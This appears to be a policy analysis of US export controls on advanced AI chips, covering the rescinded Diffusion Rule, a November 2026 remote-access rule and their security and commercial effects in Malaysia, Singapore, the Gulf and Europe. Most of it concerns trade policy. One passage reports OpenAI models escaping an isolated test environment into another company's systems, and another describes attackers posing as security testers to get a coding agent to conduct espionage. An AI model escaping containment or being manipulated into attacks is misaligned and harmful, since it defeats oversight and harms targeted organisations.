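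BIS may also regard some past services as having broken earlier rules. According to Morrison Foerster, BIS makes "significant but contestable assertions" about the legal status of data centres that gave companies from China and similar countries remote access before November. Operators can reply that BIS declared cloud computing outside its regulations in opinions from 2009 and 2014. BIS calls the new requirement a "logical extension" of existing controls. That fairly describes its purpose, but after those two opinions many companies would not have expected it.

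Goods already in transit get a separate, conditional grace period of 30 days.

### Three data centres in Malaysia

Suppose three companies each want to add 2,000 B300s to a data centre in Johor. The first is an American cloud company with customers from around the region but none from China. The second is a Malaysian company that serves local banks and universities. The third is also Malaysian and already rents 1,500 B300s to an AI developer in Beijing. Those 1,500 chips total 90 million TPP, seven and a half times the threshold.

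| | American owner | Malaysian owner, local customers | Malaysian owner, Chinese AI customer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Licence because the chips are going to Malaysia | No, if the exporter reports | Yes | Yes |
| Licence because of the customer | No | No | Yes |
| Existing services | Continue | Continue | Need a licence by 17 February 2027 |

The American company can install its chips as soon as Nvidia delivers them. The second company poses no obvious danger, but it must wait for BIS to approve an order of the same size. Its customers might rent from the American company rather than wait.

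The third company needs approval on both grounds for its new chips and a licence for its existing service. It could cut the Beijing developer's allocation to 200 B300s. The customer requirement would then no longer apply, leaving the company in the same position as the second, but it would have to find new customers for 1,300 chips. It could also sell itself to an American company, but that would remove only the destination requirement, because an American owner would also need a licence to serve the Beijing developer.

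If all three data centres were in Japan, only the third would need a licence. The treatment of the second data centre shows most clearly how much the rule relies on nationality in the five countries. BIS can defend this by arguing that it has more power over an American company, which has assets and executives in the United States, than over a Malaysian one. But an American company can also have a careless reseller, and local ownership does not make a university's data centre riskier.

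### What BIS removed with the Diffusion Rule

The November rule formally rescinds the regulations behind the Diffusion Rule, including the worldwide licence requirement for advanced chips and the quotas that depended on it. BIS also removed several licence exceptions and the new export classification for AI model weights, the internal numbers that make up a trained model. According to Morrison Foerster, the rule keeps the exception that lets manufacturers move chips through their supply chains and the worldwide reach of US jurisdiction over foreign-made chips.

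Countries such as Switzerland and Poland therefore face no ceiling or destination requirement. The older requirements return for countries that needed licences before 2025, including many in the Middle East and Central Asia. Malaysia and the other four were first threatened with a quota, then had 18 months in which most buyers needed no licence, and now need one for every shipment that isn't exempt. The exception for small orders also appears to have gone. If so, a Malaysian hospital that could have bought up to 1,700 H100s a year without a licence under the Diffusion Rule now needs a licence to buy even one.

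The rule doesn't limit how many chips Malaysia can receive. BIS could license a million for Malaysian companies or none, and American companies can bring in as many as they like. The rule also doesn't require companies to keep any share of their capacity in the United States. An American company with 2 million H100-equivalents could put 600,000 of them in Malaysia, more than four times what the Diffusion Rule's 7% limit would have allowed. The 12 million TPP threshold limits only how much computing power a data centre can provide to certain customers without a licence, and it stays the same regardless of the size of the data centre or its host country.

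Compared with a quota, the new rule allows a country's total to grow but gives local companies less certainty about their share, because they no longer have a published limit to plan around.

The rule also treats chip designers differently depending on where they are. Chip factories and packaging companies must presume that advanced chips are meant for data centres, and so fall under the strictest controls, unless they can show otherwise. BIS allows fewer ways to overcome this presumption when the designer is in a country to which advanced chips can't be exported without a licence. A Singaporean designer may therefore find it harder to have its own chips made abroad, even if it buys none from Nvidia.

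### Reactions in Malaysia and Singapore

Malaysia's trade minister, Johari Abdul Ghani, said on 18 November that data centre operators should comply with the US rules, according to AsiaOne's *Malaysia says data centres must comply with US AI chip rules* (2026). He was also seeking US clarification about licensing and about services that data centres provide to third parties, according to The Star's *Malaysia seeks US clarification on AI chip restrictions, investigates alleged re-exports* (2026). Malaysiakini's *Malaysia seeks US clarification on AI chip restrictions, probes alleged re-exports* (2026) reported that the government planned to notify 117 approved data centre projects once the United States had officially communicated its requirements. Companies also wanted clearer guidance, according to The Star's *Clearer US chip rules sought* (2026).

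On 24 November, five days after the rule took effect, the United States put Megaspeed and six related entities in Malaysia, Singapore and Thailand on the Entity List. Mustaffa (2026), in *'Sudden chill amid a boom'*, reports that Malaysia then had its investment agency tell data centres not to host the seven, lease them space or provide them with services. That instruction went further than the Entity List, which restricts the supply of American goods. A week later Johari asked the United States for the names of companies importing advanced Nvidia chips, because Malaysian authorities lacked proper records of them, according to The News International's *Malaysia asks US for Nvidia AI chip importers list* (2026).

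According to The Straits Times' *Malaysia agrees to US chip export rule for American firms* (2026), Prime Minister Anwar Ibrahim told parliament on 1 December that Malaysia would accept a condition that chips made there by American companies go only to the United States, but would not accept similar limits on Chinese companies. The November rule concerns chips going into foreign data centres, and its summary contains no such condition on Malaysian factories. Anwar seems to have been describing wider trade negotiations, so the headline goes too far in suggesting that Malaysia has agreed to the rule.

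Singapore's ministries said on 17 November that they were studying the rule and talking to affected companies and US authorities (Xinhua, *Singapore studies impact of new U.S. chip export controls*, 2026). Prime Minister Lawrence Wong offered to help the United States check how companies use chips in Singapore (Tham, *S’pore can facilitate US checks on AI chip use*, 2026). He expected the effects to be manageable and said that most chips recorded as sales to Singapore only pass through the country (CNA, *Singapore prepared to facilitate US checks on how advanced chips are deployed*). The two governments have also agreed to follow up on arrangements for "trusted access" to American technology (CNA, *Singapore, US agree to follow up on arrangements*). If these produce something like the UAE's list of approved companies, Singaporean buyers could regain some of what they lost.

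Investors reacted faster than either government. Shares in MN Holdings, a Malaysian data centre company, fell by as much as 19% during trading on 17 November, according to EconoTimes' *Malaysian Data Center Stocks Fall After U.S. AI Chip Rule* (2026), which cites The Edge Malaysia. Samuel Tan, who runs a property consultancy, told Mustaffa that investors had not left Johor but had become more selective, and that projects relying on Chinese customers could struggle to get funding. A Shanghai-based former manager of a Malaysian data centre project said that up to half of the capacity already under contract in South-East Asia "may not happen", because operators had booked large amounts of electricity in advance and reserved half of that capacity for Chinese clients. This is one anonymous estimate, and some of those clients may run shopping or social media services that fall under the recommender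 exception.

Lawyers expected more customer checks even before BIS acted. In January, *House Passes Remote Access Security Act* (Wise, 2026) advised cloud companies to prepare to verify customers and keep detailed transaction records. The House bill had not become law, but the November rule has made the same preparations necessary for any foreign data centre that might have a large Chinese customer.

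## What each kind of rule does for security

The November 2026 rule deals mainly with remote use, which is only one of the dangers of placing AI chips abroad. Smugglers can divert the chips, spies can steal the models that run on them, a host government can take over a data centre, an enemy can bomb it, and a country with enough chips can become a rival centre of AI development. The Diffusion Rule's quotas and share limits each helped with some of these dangers, but its security conditions for validated companies often dealt with them more directly.

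| Threat | National quota | Firm-level share limit | Conditions on validated companies |
|---|---|---|---|
| Diversion of chips | Limits the surplus in a country | Little effect | Secure shipping and disposal |
| Remote use by a rival state | Limits the chips for rent there | No effect | Permission needed for frontier training |
| Theft of model weights | No effect | Little effect | Strict storage and access rules |
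| Seizure or coercion by the host | Limits what the host can gain | Limits what the company can lose | Procedures against seizure |
| Physical attack | Limits the loss in one country | Limits each company's loss there | Guards, but no air defence |
| Rival centre of frontier AI | Limits local companies | Keeps approved companies' capacity in partner countries | Permission needed for frontier training elsewhere |

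### Diversion of chips

A quota limits how many chips a smuggler could find in a country, but it doesn't make those chips harder to move. Epoch AI estimates that 660,000 H100-equivalents were smuggled into China through 2025. That many would fit within the combined three-year ceilings of 14 countries, and the quotas covered about 150. Smugglers could have continued by spreading their purchases across countries, without any country exceeding its limit.

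A share limit has even less effect on security. An American cloud company with 7% of its capacity in Malaysia guards its chips there no better than one with 10%. Large cloud companies are probably safer owners than little-known resellers, whatever share of their chips they keep at home, because they use their chips for years and would risk losing a worldwide approval by selling them illegally.

The conditions for validated companies covered the moments when chips are easiest to steal. Under the U.S. Department of Commerce's *AI Diffusion Rule* (2025), a company had to use vetted shippers, record who held the chips in transit, inspect them on arrival and report any theft or loss to BIS within 30 days. It also needed a verifiable way to dispose of old chips. Ordinary buyers under the quota had none of these obligations unless BIS added similar terms to their licences.

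### Remote use by Chinese companies

In ChinaTalk's *EMERGENCY EDITION*, a podcast panel recorded when the Diffusion Rule came out, Lennart Heim of the research institute RAND said that a country must possess a missile to use it, whereas a developer can use AI chips on another continent. Dylan Patel of SemiAnalysis said on the same panel that ByteDance, the Chinese company behind TikTok, was a top customer of Oracle, Google and several other cloud companies.

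CSIS reported in early 2025 that ByteDance would probably lease 628 megawatts of data centre capacity in Malaysia by 2027, about 18% of the country's projected total. DayOne, a data centre company formerly called GDS, was adding 415 megawatts by 2026, much of it for ByteDance, so the two figures probably overlap. If each megawatt supported as much computing as at Anthropic's Indiana campus, 628 megawatts could run about 400,000 H100s, eight times Malaysia's quota. The number is probably lower, because ByteDance also needs ordinary servers for its video services.

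In November 2025 the Financial Times reported that Alibaba and ByteDance were training their newest language models in South-East Asian data centres. The same month, the Wall Street Journal traced about 2,300 of Nvidia's Blackwell chips to a data centre in Indonesia that served INF Tech, a Shanghai AI company. Those chips have a combined TPP equal to that of more than 5,000 H100s. That would have used only about a tenth of Indonesia's quota, but it is about seven times the 12 million TPP at which the November 2026 rule requires a licence.

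The evidence from 2026 is less precise. It includes the anonymous estimate that half of the electricity booked by South-East Asian operators was reserved for Chinese clients. Nobody publishes a total for Chinese rentals, and most figures come from industry analysts or unnamed sources. These sources agree, however, that large Chinese developers rent advanced chips abroad and that Malaysia is a major location for these rentals.

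Neither the national quota nor the firm-level share limits would have stopped Chinese customers from renting chips. A Malaysian company could have filled the whole national quota and rented all 50,000 H100s to one customer in Beijing. An American company could have met all three share limits while renting chips in Virginia to ByteDance. Moving capacity from Malaysia to Virginia would make it easier for US officials to inspect, but a Chinese customer could still use it.

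The Diffusion Rule's conditions for validated companies went further. For customers from outside the partner countries, however, they restricted only the training of controlled models, meaning closed models above the frontier threshold. BIS wrote that it would restrict rentals for inference only if the United States imposed equivalent limits domestically. A Chinese company could also have rented chips to train a model below the threshold. BIS has since paid more attention to remote users. Even its January 2026 Federal Register policy on selling H200-class chips to China requires buyers there to screen remote users and block unauthorised ones.

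### Theft of model weights

A thief who copies a model's weights gets the trained model without needing the chips used to train it. At 16 bits per parameter, the weights of a trillion-parameter model take up 2 terabytes, which fits on a single portable drive. Limits on the number of chips in a country therefore offer almost no protection against this kind of theft, because a country with 1,000 chips could hold the same model as one with a million.

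A share limit might reduce the number of foreign sites that hold valuable weights, but hackers can also attack sites in the United States. Security depends much more on how well a company guards each copy, and the conditions for validated companies covered this in detail. Their data centres had to meet FedRAMP High, the US government's standard for its most sensitive unclassified cloud systems, and an accredited outside assessor had to confirm this every year. Server rooms could not have windows. Each site needed either a round-the-clock guard patrol or an intrusion alarm with a 15-minute response time.

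For the most advanced closed models, the company had to keep the weights on machines that no other organisation used. It also had to limit how fast data could leave through each connection to them. Any connection fast enough to leak the full weights within six months could offer only a narrow, carefully reviewed interface, such as one for sending questions and receiving answers. For the 2-terabyte model, the six-month limit works out as

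2,000,000,000,000 bytes ÷ 15,800,000 seconds ≈ 127,000 bytes per second

That is slower than an ordinary home internet connection. A popular chatbot sends out more text than this across all its users, so the company would have had to make sure that no answer could carry pieces of the weights.

BIS would also have checked each company for Chinese influence using factors from the rules for US defence contractors, along with the company's finances, its managers' connections and any record of illegal technology transfers. Companies had to report investors from arms-embargoed countries, but companies listed on a partner country's stock exchange could leave out stakes below 1% or $1 million, whichever was lower. In a company worth $1 trillion, $1 million buys one millionth of the shares, so the exception would have covered hardly any professional investors.

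Staff checks were similarly strict. Companies had to deny unescorted data-centre access to anyone who had worked for the Chinese government, military or intelligence services. Former employees of private Chinese companies needed extra vetting.

A separate rule governed where companies could store model weights. A validated company could store the most advanced closed weights in partner countries. It could also store them in any other country not under an arms embargo, if a company from a partner country owned or operated the site and the site met the security standards. So an American developer could have run its best model from an American-owned data centre in India, but not from one that an Indian company owned and ran, even if it held very few chips.

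These conditions would have protected weights far better than either location limit, since they covered every validated site, large or small. Heim called the explicit requirements to protect weights unprecedented. But companies had until 15 January 2026 to meet the cybersecurity and staffing standards, so one that BIS approved in spring 2025 could have filled a data centre months before fully securing it. Jimmy Goodrich, another member of the ChinaTalk panel, noted that the largest cloud companies already had FedRAMP certification, although they would have had to extend it to new foreign sites. FedRAMP is also a standard for unclassified government data, and may not stop a foreign intelligence service determined to get a particular model.

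American ownership doesn't guarantee good security either. Woodward and Rogoyski describe how, in July 2026, several OpenAI models got out of a test environment that the company believed was isolated and reached the production systems of another company, Hugging Face. Nobody stole any weights, but the failure happened at a leading American developer. Woodward and Rogoyski blame inadequate isolation and the decision to run the models with reduced safeguards.

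The rule exempted models whose developers publish the weights. Those models are catching up with closed ones, so a country that wants a capable hacking model may soon have little need to steal one. In a British and American government test that Woodward and Rogoyski cite, the Chinese open-weight model Kimi K3 completed a simulated attack on a company network once in ten attempts, while the strongest closed models succeeded six or seven times.

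### Seizure and coercion by the host government

A host government controls a data centre's electricity, permits and police protection. It could seize the chips, or threaten to close the site unless the owner lets the government's security services use them. No government is publicly known to have seized a large AI data centre, so the arguments about this threat are still hypothetical.

The two instruments protect different parties. A share limit protects the company from pressure by a host government. Suppose the American company with 2 million H100-equivalents has 7% of them in a country whose government demands free use of the site. The company could refuse, lose the data centre and keep 93% of its capacity. If it had 40% there, it might give in.

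The US government would care more about how much compute the host gained. The company's 7% is 140,000 H100-equivalents, nearly three times the national quota, and the host could make the same demand of every other American company on its territory. If the five largest owners had each put 7% of their end-2025 capacity in one country, its government could have seized about 750,000 H100-equivalents. Running at 40% of peak speed, those chips would take less than three weeks to perform the 5 × 10²⁶ operations used to train Grok 4.

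A true national quota would cap that total, but the Diffusion Rule's quota excluded validated companies. Some of those would have been local companies with national status, which might find it harder than Microsoft would to refuse their own government.

Seized chips would still run, but the new owner would need engineers and spare parts, and would probably get no more chips from the United States. A government that expects large deliveries every year therefore has a strong reason not to seize the data centres in its country. Once the country has filled its quota, the government no longer has that reason, at least until the next allocation.

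The Diffusion Rule required validated companies to have "procedures in place to address and prevent seizure of chips", but did not specify them. A company could arrange to erase its weights and lock its machines from abroad. That would protect the model, but the host country might eventually get the hardware working again. The rule also required defences against tampering, which might have delayed that.

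Governments can also use chips on their own territory to put pressure on foreigners. In June 2026 the US Commerce Department ordered Anthropic to get licences before providing its two most advanced models to any foreign person. According to Woodward and Rogoyski, the company couldn't quickly separate foreign users from American ones, so it switched the models off for everyone, and businesses and government users in allied countries lost access without warning. For those customers, a rule that keeps most computing capacity in the United States increases the risk of coercion. A data centre at home would help them only if it ran a model that Washington could not withdraw.

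### The attacks on Gulf data centres

Iranian drones hit Gulf data centres in March 2026, at the start of the Iran war. Amazon confirmed that drones directly struck two of its facilities in the UAE and that another landed near a facility in Bahrain and damaged it (Fortune, 2026). The strikes damaged buildings and cut power, and water from fire suppression caused further damage. The Uptime Institute, a data centre research group, called the strikes the first confirmed military attack on a hyperscale cloud provider, according to Tom's Hardware's *Iranian drone strikes hit three AWS data centers in the UAE*.

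Iran said it had chosen these targets. Its Revolutionary Guards claimed responsibility and cited Amazon's support for the US military (Haranas, 2026, *AWS ‘Unable To Restore’ Data Centers Hit By Iran Strikes*). Iranian media said the attack on Bahrain was meant to reveal how such centres supported enemy military and intelligence work (Kahn, 2026, *Iran’s attacks on Amazon data centers in UAE, Bahrain*). *Iran claims it destroyed Amazon's main data hub in Bahrain* (TechSpot, 2026) reports that in July Iran also claimed to have destroyed Amazon's main Bahrain site with cruise missiles. Later accounts of the damage mention only drones, so that claim is best treated as unconfirmed.

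Amazon divides each cloud region into several "availability zones", separate groups of data centres, so that customers' services can keep running if one fails. The first strikes knocked out two of the three zones in the UAE. In April a second zone failed in Bahrain, taking that whole region offline. On 15 September Amazon announced that it could not recover data held only in Bahrain or only in one of the UAE zones (Markovic 2026, *Iranian strikes on AWS facilities left customer data beyond recovery in Bahrain*). Most customers had already moved to other regions, using backups or data they could still reach.

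These were general cloud facilities, and Amazon has not said whether it lost any AI chips. But AI data centres depend on the same exposed equipment. Sam Winter-Levy of the Carnegie Endowment, whom Kahn quotes, notes that an attacker can shut down a data centre by destroying some of its cooling units, without touching the servers. The guards and alarms that the Diffusion Rule required would not have stopped a drone.

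The UAE's planned AI campus, which would cover 26 square kilometres, would be a much larger target. At the Indiana campus's ratio of computing capacity to power, its full 5 gigawatts could run about 3.2 million H100-equivalents, roughly a fifth of the world's total at the end of 2025. In April, Iran's armed forces threatened Stargate UAE in a video that showed its location on a map. Two people familiar with the matter confirmed to Reuters that the site is near Al Dhafra Air Base, which hosts American troops and has also been attacked. Besides spreading out the later phases, officials are considering missile interceptors, electronic jamming, underground halls and, for the most sensitive data, sites inside mountains. G42 says work is going ahead as planned.

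The attacks are good evidence against concentrating capacity in one country, or even one region. Amazon's zones protected customers against a local fire or power cut, but an enemy could reach several of them at once. Customers with copies on another continent did much better. The Diffusion Rule's country limit would have kept an approved company from losing more than 7% of its computing power in any one middle-group country. But the limit applied to each country separately, so a company could have put 7% each in the UAE, Bahrain and Saudi Arabia, exposing 21% of its computing power to the same war while still meeting the 25% limit.

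A national quota would have limited the total loss, but a country could have put its whole allocation in one building. The 50% home requirement also allows this kind of concentration, since an American company could meet it with a single huge campus. It would still have kept half of each American company's capacity out of this war, because Iran cannot easily strike the United States. Spreading chips across many sites is expensive, because each site needs its own guards, vetted staff and perhaps air defences.

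### Keeping frontier training in partner countries

The remaining threat is that another country could develop the most advanced AI itself. In the CNAS report *Global Compute and National Security*, Egan (2025) argues that the United States should keep frontier training at home and in its closest allies while supplying other partners with computing capacity below that level. The country that trains the best models can study, use and secure them before others have them. It can then use its computing power to run experiments that lead to better models, which may reinforce its lead. Egan worries that, without safeguards, undemocratic countries with plenty of money and energy could overtake the United States. She also wants help from Australia and Britain, because power shortages and slow permitting could hold back construction in the United States.

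The share limits would have kept American and allied companies from moving most of their capacity to the Gulf, but they did not apply to a Gulf company building there as a national validated end user. Quotas and the fixed ceilings on such users would have limited that company. A share limit is therefore the better tool if Washington mainly fears that its own companies will leave, but it needs a ceiling if it fears a state-backed competitor. Few countries could become such a competitor. Woodward and Rogoyski estimate that the cost of leading-edge AI grows by a factor of two to three and a half each year, which most governments could not keep up with even without limits on their chips.

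A ceiling also could not keep a particular dangerous ability out of other countries for long. Egan cites research that the computing power needed to reach a given level of ability halves about every eight months. After two years, a country would need only an eighth as much to match today's best model. With 50,000 H100s, the training run that would take nine to ten months today would then take about five weeks. The ceiling could still preserve the leading developers' lead, because they would have better models by then.

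Linked data centres weaken any limit that applies to one country at a time. Several sites can each train a copy of a model on different data and regularly combine what the copies have learned. Google trained the largest version of its first Gemini model across several data centres in 2023. Five neighbouring countries that had each filled their quota could pool 250,000 H100s if their connections were fast enough. The Diffusion Rule barred validated companies from training a controlled model even "in part" outside the partner countries without permission, so they could not have got around the condition by connecting a site in Malaysia to one in Japan. The general quota rules had no such ban for a local company training its own model, although BIS could have written one into individual licences.

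This condition did more than the share limits to keep frontier training in partner countries, because 7% of a large company's chips could be enough for a frontier training run. But to enforce it, inspectors would have had to tell training from other work on the same chips, whereas a limit on the number of chips can be at least partly enforced through shipping records.

Controls on training also don't cover how people use finished models. In 2025, a group that Anthropic linked to the Chinese state used the company's coding agent to spy on about thirty organisations. Woodward and Rogoyski report that the AI did an estimated 80 to 90% of the tactical work. The attackers had trained no frontier model and needed no chips of their own. They pretended to be security testers to trick an American model into helping them. Britain's National Cyber Security Centre found that a full attempt at a simulated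 attack on a company cost about £65 in early 2026, although no public model then completed the whole attack. At that price, even the smallest chip allowance in the Diffusion Rule would be enough for a great many attempts.

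## What each kind of rule costs companies and countries

Even if a quota and a share limit left the same number of chips in Malaysia, different companies would bear the cost. BIS never enforced the Diffusion Rule's quotas, so there are only forecasts of their effects, many of them from companies with money at stake.

### Who loses when a limit binds

A quota most hurts buyers in a capped country who order late or have no validated status. The cost to chipmakers depends on how scarce chips are. If Nvidia can sell every chip it makes, a chip that cannot go to Malaysia goes to a buyer in Texas, perhaps at a slightly lower price. If chips are plentiful, Nvidia has no other buyer for that chip and loses the sale.

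In the short run, the limits on some 150 countries would make chips scarcer in those countries and easier to get elsewhere, since factories would make as many chips as before. Brookings' *The new AI diffusion export control rule will undermine US AI leadership*, though, describes the limits as "government-mandated global compute scarcity".

The Semiconductor Industry Association (2025) pointed out that BIS excluded sales through distributors from the small-order exception, which the White House expected to spare most ordinary buyers. The exclusion applied even when the manufacturer knew the final customer, so a hospital that bought its servers from a local reseller would have needed a licence and competed with cloud companies for its country's quota.

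Share limits are most expensive for companies that do most of their business abroad. An American company with 30,000 H100s at home and 70,000 abroad would have needed another 40,000 at home to meet the 50% limit, whether or not it had American customers for them. A company with 70,000 at home and 30,000 abroad would already have met it.

### Three companies expanding in Malaysia

Suppose three cloud companies each want to add 10,000 H100-equivalents in Malaysia. Each would need about 2,600 B300s, which would cost roughly $200 million at Patel and colleagues' estimated price for the server version.

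| | Large American company | Small American company | Malaysian company |
|---|---|---|---|
| H100-equivalents it owns | 2 million, with 50,000 in Malaysia | 20,000, all in the United States | 20,000, all in Malaysia |
| With universal status | Can add the chips | Needs about 113,000 more outside Malaysia first | Not eligible |
| With ordinary licences, if the quota has room | Does not need them | Uses a fifth of the quota | Uses a fifth of the quota |
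| Without validated status, if the quota is full | Not affected, because it has universal status | Up to 1,700 a year | Up to 1,700 a year |

The 113,000 extra H100-equivalents would cost the small American company about $2.2 billion, eleven times as much as the expansion itself. It would probably apply for ordinary licences instead, and so compete with the Malaysian company. If other buyers had already filled the quota, each company would need almost six years of small orders to get its chips.

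Both could also seek national status, but would have to meet the FedRAMP High security standard. The usual FedRAMP approval process takes 12 to 18 months, compared with one to three months for commercial standards, according to OpenAI's proposals for the White House's AI Action Plan (Lehane, 2025). The largest American cloud companies already had certified sites and could spread the cost of adding more over millions of chips.

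This advantage can also bring them customers. In October 2025, OpenAI's infrastructure chief called Oracle "our one-stop-shop for any country", partly because Oracle handled chip export controls for OpenAI, according to Bloomberg Law's *OpenAI Says Oracle Helping Handle Chip Export Controls* (2025). A small cloud company would struggle to offer the same service in dozens of countries.

### Company objections to the quotas

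SIA argued that a ceiling would encourage companies to apply early and for more chips than they needed, partly to block competitors. It also complained that replacing a failed chip one for one could use up quota, which would have hurt even companies with no plans to grow. SIA represents chipmakers, which would lose sales in capped countries if they could not resell the chips elsewhere.

Nvidia, which had a large interest in foreign sales, accused the Biden administration of trying to "rig market outcomes" but did not distinguish quotas from share limits. Fortune (2025) reported that the company earned more abroad than in the United States and got 17% of its revenue from China. These figures may overstate how many chips stayed abroad, since many chips recorded as sales to Singapore, for example, only pass through it.

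Lehane asked the government to "eliminate country caps on compute" but keep the three groups of countries. Under OpenAI's proposal, the middle group would have contained only countries with a history of letting controlled chips leak to China and similar destinations. Lehane did not mention the share limits, which would have affected OpenAI less directly because it rents most of its computing capacity.

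Some industry groups liked parts of the rule. In its *Letter to Secretary Lutnick on AI Diffusion Rule* (2025), the American technology trade group TechNet supported the rule's flexibility on small purchases and its "country approach rather than end-use approach". Sellers can check where chips are going more easily than they can check what a customer will do with them. TechNet also wanted a more permissive system for allies.

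Anthropic's *Comment on the Framework for Artificial Intelligence Diffusion* (2025) supported the rule but asked BIS to lower the limit for small orders, because smugglers could place many of them. The limit was 1,700 H100s, worth about $40 million. The comment also proposed letting middle-group countries get more chips if they signed anti-smuggling agreements with the United States. Anthropic trains its models on chips in a scarce market and competes with Chinese developers, so it could gain if fewer chips went abroad.

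### Company objections to the share limits

Oracle made the most detailed case against the share limits. *America Last?* (Glueck, 2025) argues that a given number of chips in a country is either dangerous or harmless, yet the rule would have let a company send more chips abroad whenever it installed more at home, even if the chips at home ran games or office software. This is a good objection if the limits were meant to prevent dangerous clusters. It is weaker if they were meant to keep most computing capacity in the United States, since a ratio does that whatever the chips are used for.

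Glueck, an Oracle executive, also divides 25% by 7% to calculate that the limits "effectively" reduced 143 countries to three and a half. But that is the minimum number of countries a company would need to use its full 25%. It could also have put 1% of its capacity in each of 25 countries. Oracle had a particular reason to object to the 7% limit, which Patel and colleagues thought could leave some of the company's planned Malaysian capacity unused.

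SIA complained that the universal status scheme seemed designed to create a "global oligopoly" of a few large cloud companies at the expense of smaller American ones. The example in Malaysia supports this concern, although national status and ordinary licences still gave smaller companies some options.

In *The Trump administration can avoid a strategic misstep*, Microsoft asked the government to drop the "quantitative caps" and keep the security standards, without distinguishing the quotas from the share limits. Microsoft would likely have been a universal validated end user, which the quotas did not cover, so its complaint about limits on American companies probably concerned mainly the 25% and 7% share limits. Microsoft also reported that customers in middle-group countries were already worried about getting enough capacity in future.

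Microsoft planned to spend $80 billion on AI infrastructure that year, more than half of it in the United States, so the 50% limit would have been a small burden. It could also meet the security standards more easily than smaller rivals. But Fortune reports that Microsoft and Oracle had lobbied against the rule, which is evidence that the big cloud companies had not asked for it.

Google, another company that could have qualified for universal status, warned against "disproportionate burdens on U.S. cloud service providers", according to Just Security.

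### Governments in the middle group

The rule divided the European Union, with 10 members in the partner group and 17 in the middle group. The European Commission objected in the *Joint Statement by Executive Vice-President Henna Virkkunen and Commissioner Maroš Šefčovič* that the EU was an economic opportunity for the United States, "not a security risk".

Estonia called the US decision to curb AI chip exports "thoughtless and harmful", according to AFP's *Estonia slams 'harmful' US curbs on AI chip exports* (2025). The Lithuanian Foreign Ministry's *Joint Statement of the Foreign Affairs Ministers of Estonia, Latvia and Lithuania* warned of "artificial divisions in the EU Single Market". Companies in that market can normally set up in any member state on equal terms. Under the US rule, an Estonian company's data centre in Germany would not have qualified for the exception that covered German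 companies' data centres there.

Poland reacted most strongly. Its digital affairs minister, Krzysztof Gawkowski, called the decision "incomprehensible", said the United States had not told Poland beforehand, and wanted all EU countries treated the same, according to PAP's *Poland seeks clarity on US AI chip export restrictions* (2025). President Andrzej Duda expected the lower status to work "to Poland's detriment", according to Small Wars Journal.

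Gawkowski's deputy, Dariusz Standerski, was more measured. He said in Notes from Poland's *Concern as Poland including on US list of countries* (2025) that Poland was using less than 10% of its new limit, and that the limit would not hold back its AI development that year or the next but would be a problem in the long term. This forecast was reasonable, because if Poland had started 2025 with 5,000 H100s and its stock had grown 2.5-fold a year, its new purchases would have reached the limit in the second half of 2027. By then BIS would have been reviewing the figure for later years.

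Portugal was also surprised to be in the middle group. ECO News' *US government to re-evaluate restrictions on Portugal's chip purchases* reported that Washington was willing to reconsider after the comment period ended on 15 May, but that Portugal's closeness to China was an obstacle. The quota would have been generous at first. Its 50,000 H100s would need about 80 megawatts, based on the ratio of computing to power at Anthropic's Indiana campus, while Portugal had about 60 megawatts of computing capacity in 2025. But the Portuguese government wants 700 to 1,000 megawatts by 2030, according to the law firm PLMJ's *National Artificial Intelligence Agenda*, and the quota would have covered about a tenth of that.

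Glueck reports that a leaked draft of the rule listed 20 partner countries, and that Switzerland and Poland were dropped in the final two weeks. Microsoft named Switzerland, India and Israel among the friendly countries where the limits would affect its data centres. India raised the issue in broader talks with Washington. In February 2025, President Trump and Prime Minister Narendra Modi promised a joint plan to remove obstacles to building large AI data centres in India with American technology.

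In May 2025, BIS announced that it would not enforce the rule, saying that putting dozens of countries in a second tier would have damaged relations with them (The Portugal News, 2025). The EU soon got a more generous arrangement. Bermingham's *EU to curb AI chip flows to China* describes a trade deal that August that included $40 billion of American AI chips and security standards to stop technology from leaking. At Patel and colleagues' price, $40 billion would buy about 530,000 GB300s, equivalent to 2 million H100s, whereas the 17 EU members in the middle group would have had a combined quota of about 850,000.

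The political effect lasted longer than the rule. When the US government restricted Anthropic's most advanced models in June 2026, Virkkunen again said that Europe was "not a security risk" (The Star, *EU tech chief says Europe 'not a security risk'*, 2026).

### Whether customers would have turned to China

American companies most often argued that limits would drive customers to Chinese suppliers. Microsoft called the rule a "gift" to China's AI sector and compared it to China's rise in 5G telecommunications. In *Export Control Diffusion Confusion*, a post about an early draft of the rule, Glueck (2025) predicted that it would shrink the global chip market for American companies by 80% and hand it to the Chinese.

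The 80% figure is not credible as a share of AI computing power. Countries other than the United States and China have together received only about 18% of the capacity added since 2022. Even if American companies had lost every sale in the middle group, they would have lost less than a fifth of the market, although that share might have grown later.

China also had few chips to sell. In June 2025 Jeffrey Kessler, who runs BIS, told Congress that Huawei could make at most 200,000 AI chips that year and that most or all of them would go to companies in China. Anthropic rates Huawei's Ascend 910C at 780 trillion operations per second at 16 bits, which is a TPP of 12,480, or about 0.8 H100s. All 200,000 chips would have equalled roughly 158,000 H100s, enough to match the quotas of three of about 150 countries.

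The outlook for 2026 is similar. Huawei's output is expected to be below 4% of Nvidia's, so exporting a tenth of it would give foreign customers less than 0.4% of what Nvidia produces. Chinese developers rent Nvidia chips in South-East Asia and smugglers still find buyers in China, which also suggests a shortage.

In May 2025, a Malaysian deputy minister announced plans for 3,000 servers with Huawei's Ascend chips, but the minister's office withdrew the remarks a day later. Days earlier, BIS had warned that using Ascend chips anywhere probably violated US export controls, according to CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University. A company that bought them therefore risked losing access to American technology.

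Buyers would also have paid more for power. By Anthropic's figures, the 910C does about half as much computing per watt as Nvidia's GB200. That is a serious disadvantage in Singapore, where land and electricity are scarce, but a country with cheap energy and no other way to get chips might accept it.

Huawei's production is better evidence of what would have happened under quotas than low exports since 2025, because most middle-group buyers could get Nvidia chips without a cap during that period. It shows that China could not have filled a large supply gap in the rule's first two years, but it is less informative about later years. Egan warned that Chinese investment could eventually create a supply chain outside US control, and quotas would have given Huawei customers who could not buy more from Nvidia.

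Customers could also have switched to Chinese services without buying Chinese chips. SIA noted that Alibaba and Huawei were expanding their cloud services abroad, and Glueck expected foreign customers to use Chinese models such as DeepSeek's through Chinese cloud companies. A company in Brazil, for example, can adopt a Chinese model with very few chips of its own. This kind of switching was a more realistic danger than large exports of Huawei hardware, although Chinese cloud companies would still need chips to serve many customers.

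### Power, construction time and the cost of building at home

Companies place data centres where they can get power and network connections, as Glueck points out. Microsoft says many services also have to run near their users to respond quickly. A quota can prevent a company from building at the best foreign site, but it doesn't require the company to build anywhere else. A share limit can make foreign expansion depend on American construction, which may be slow because new US transmission lines can take ten years or more, as Lehane writes.

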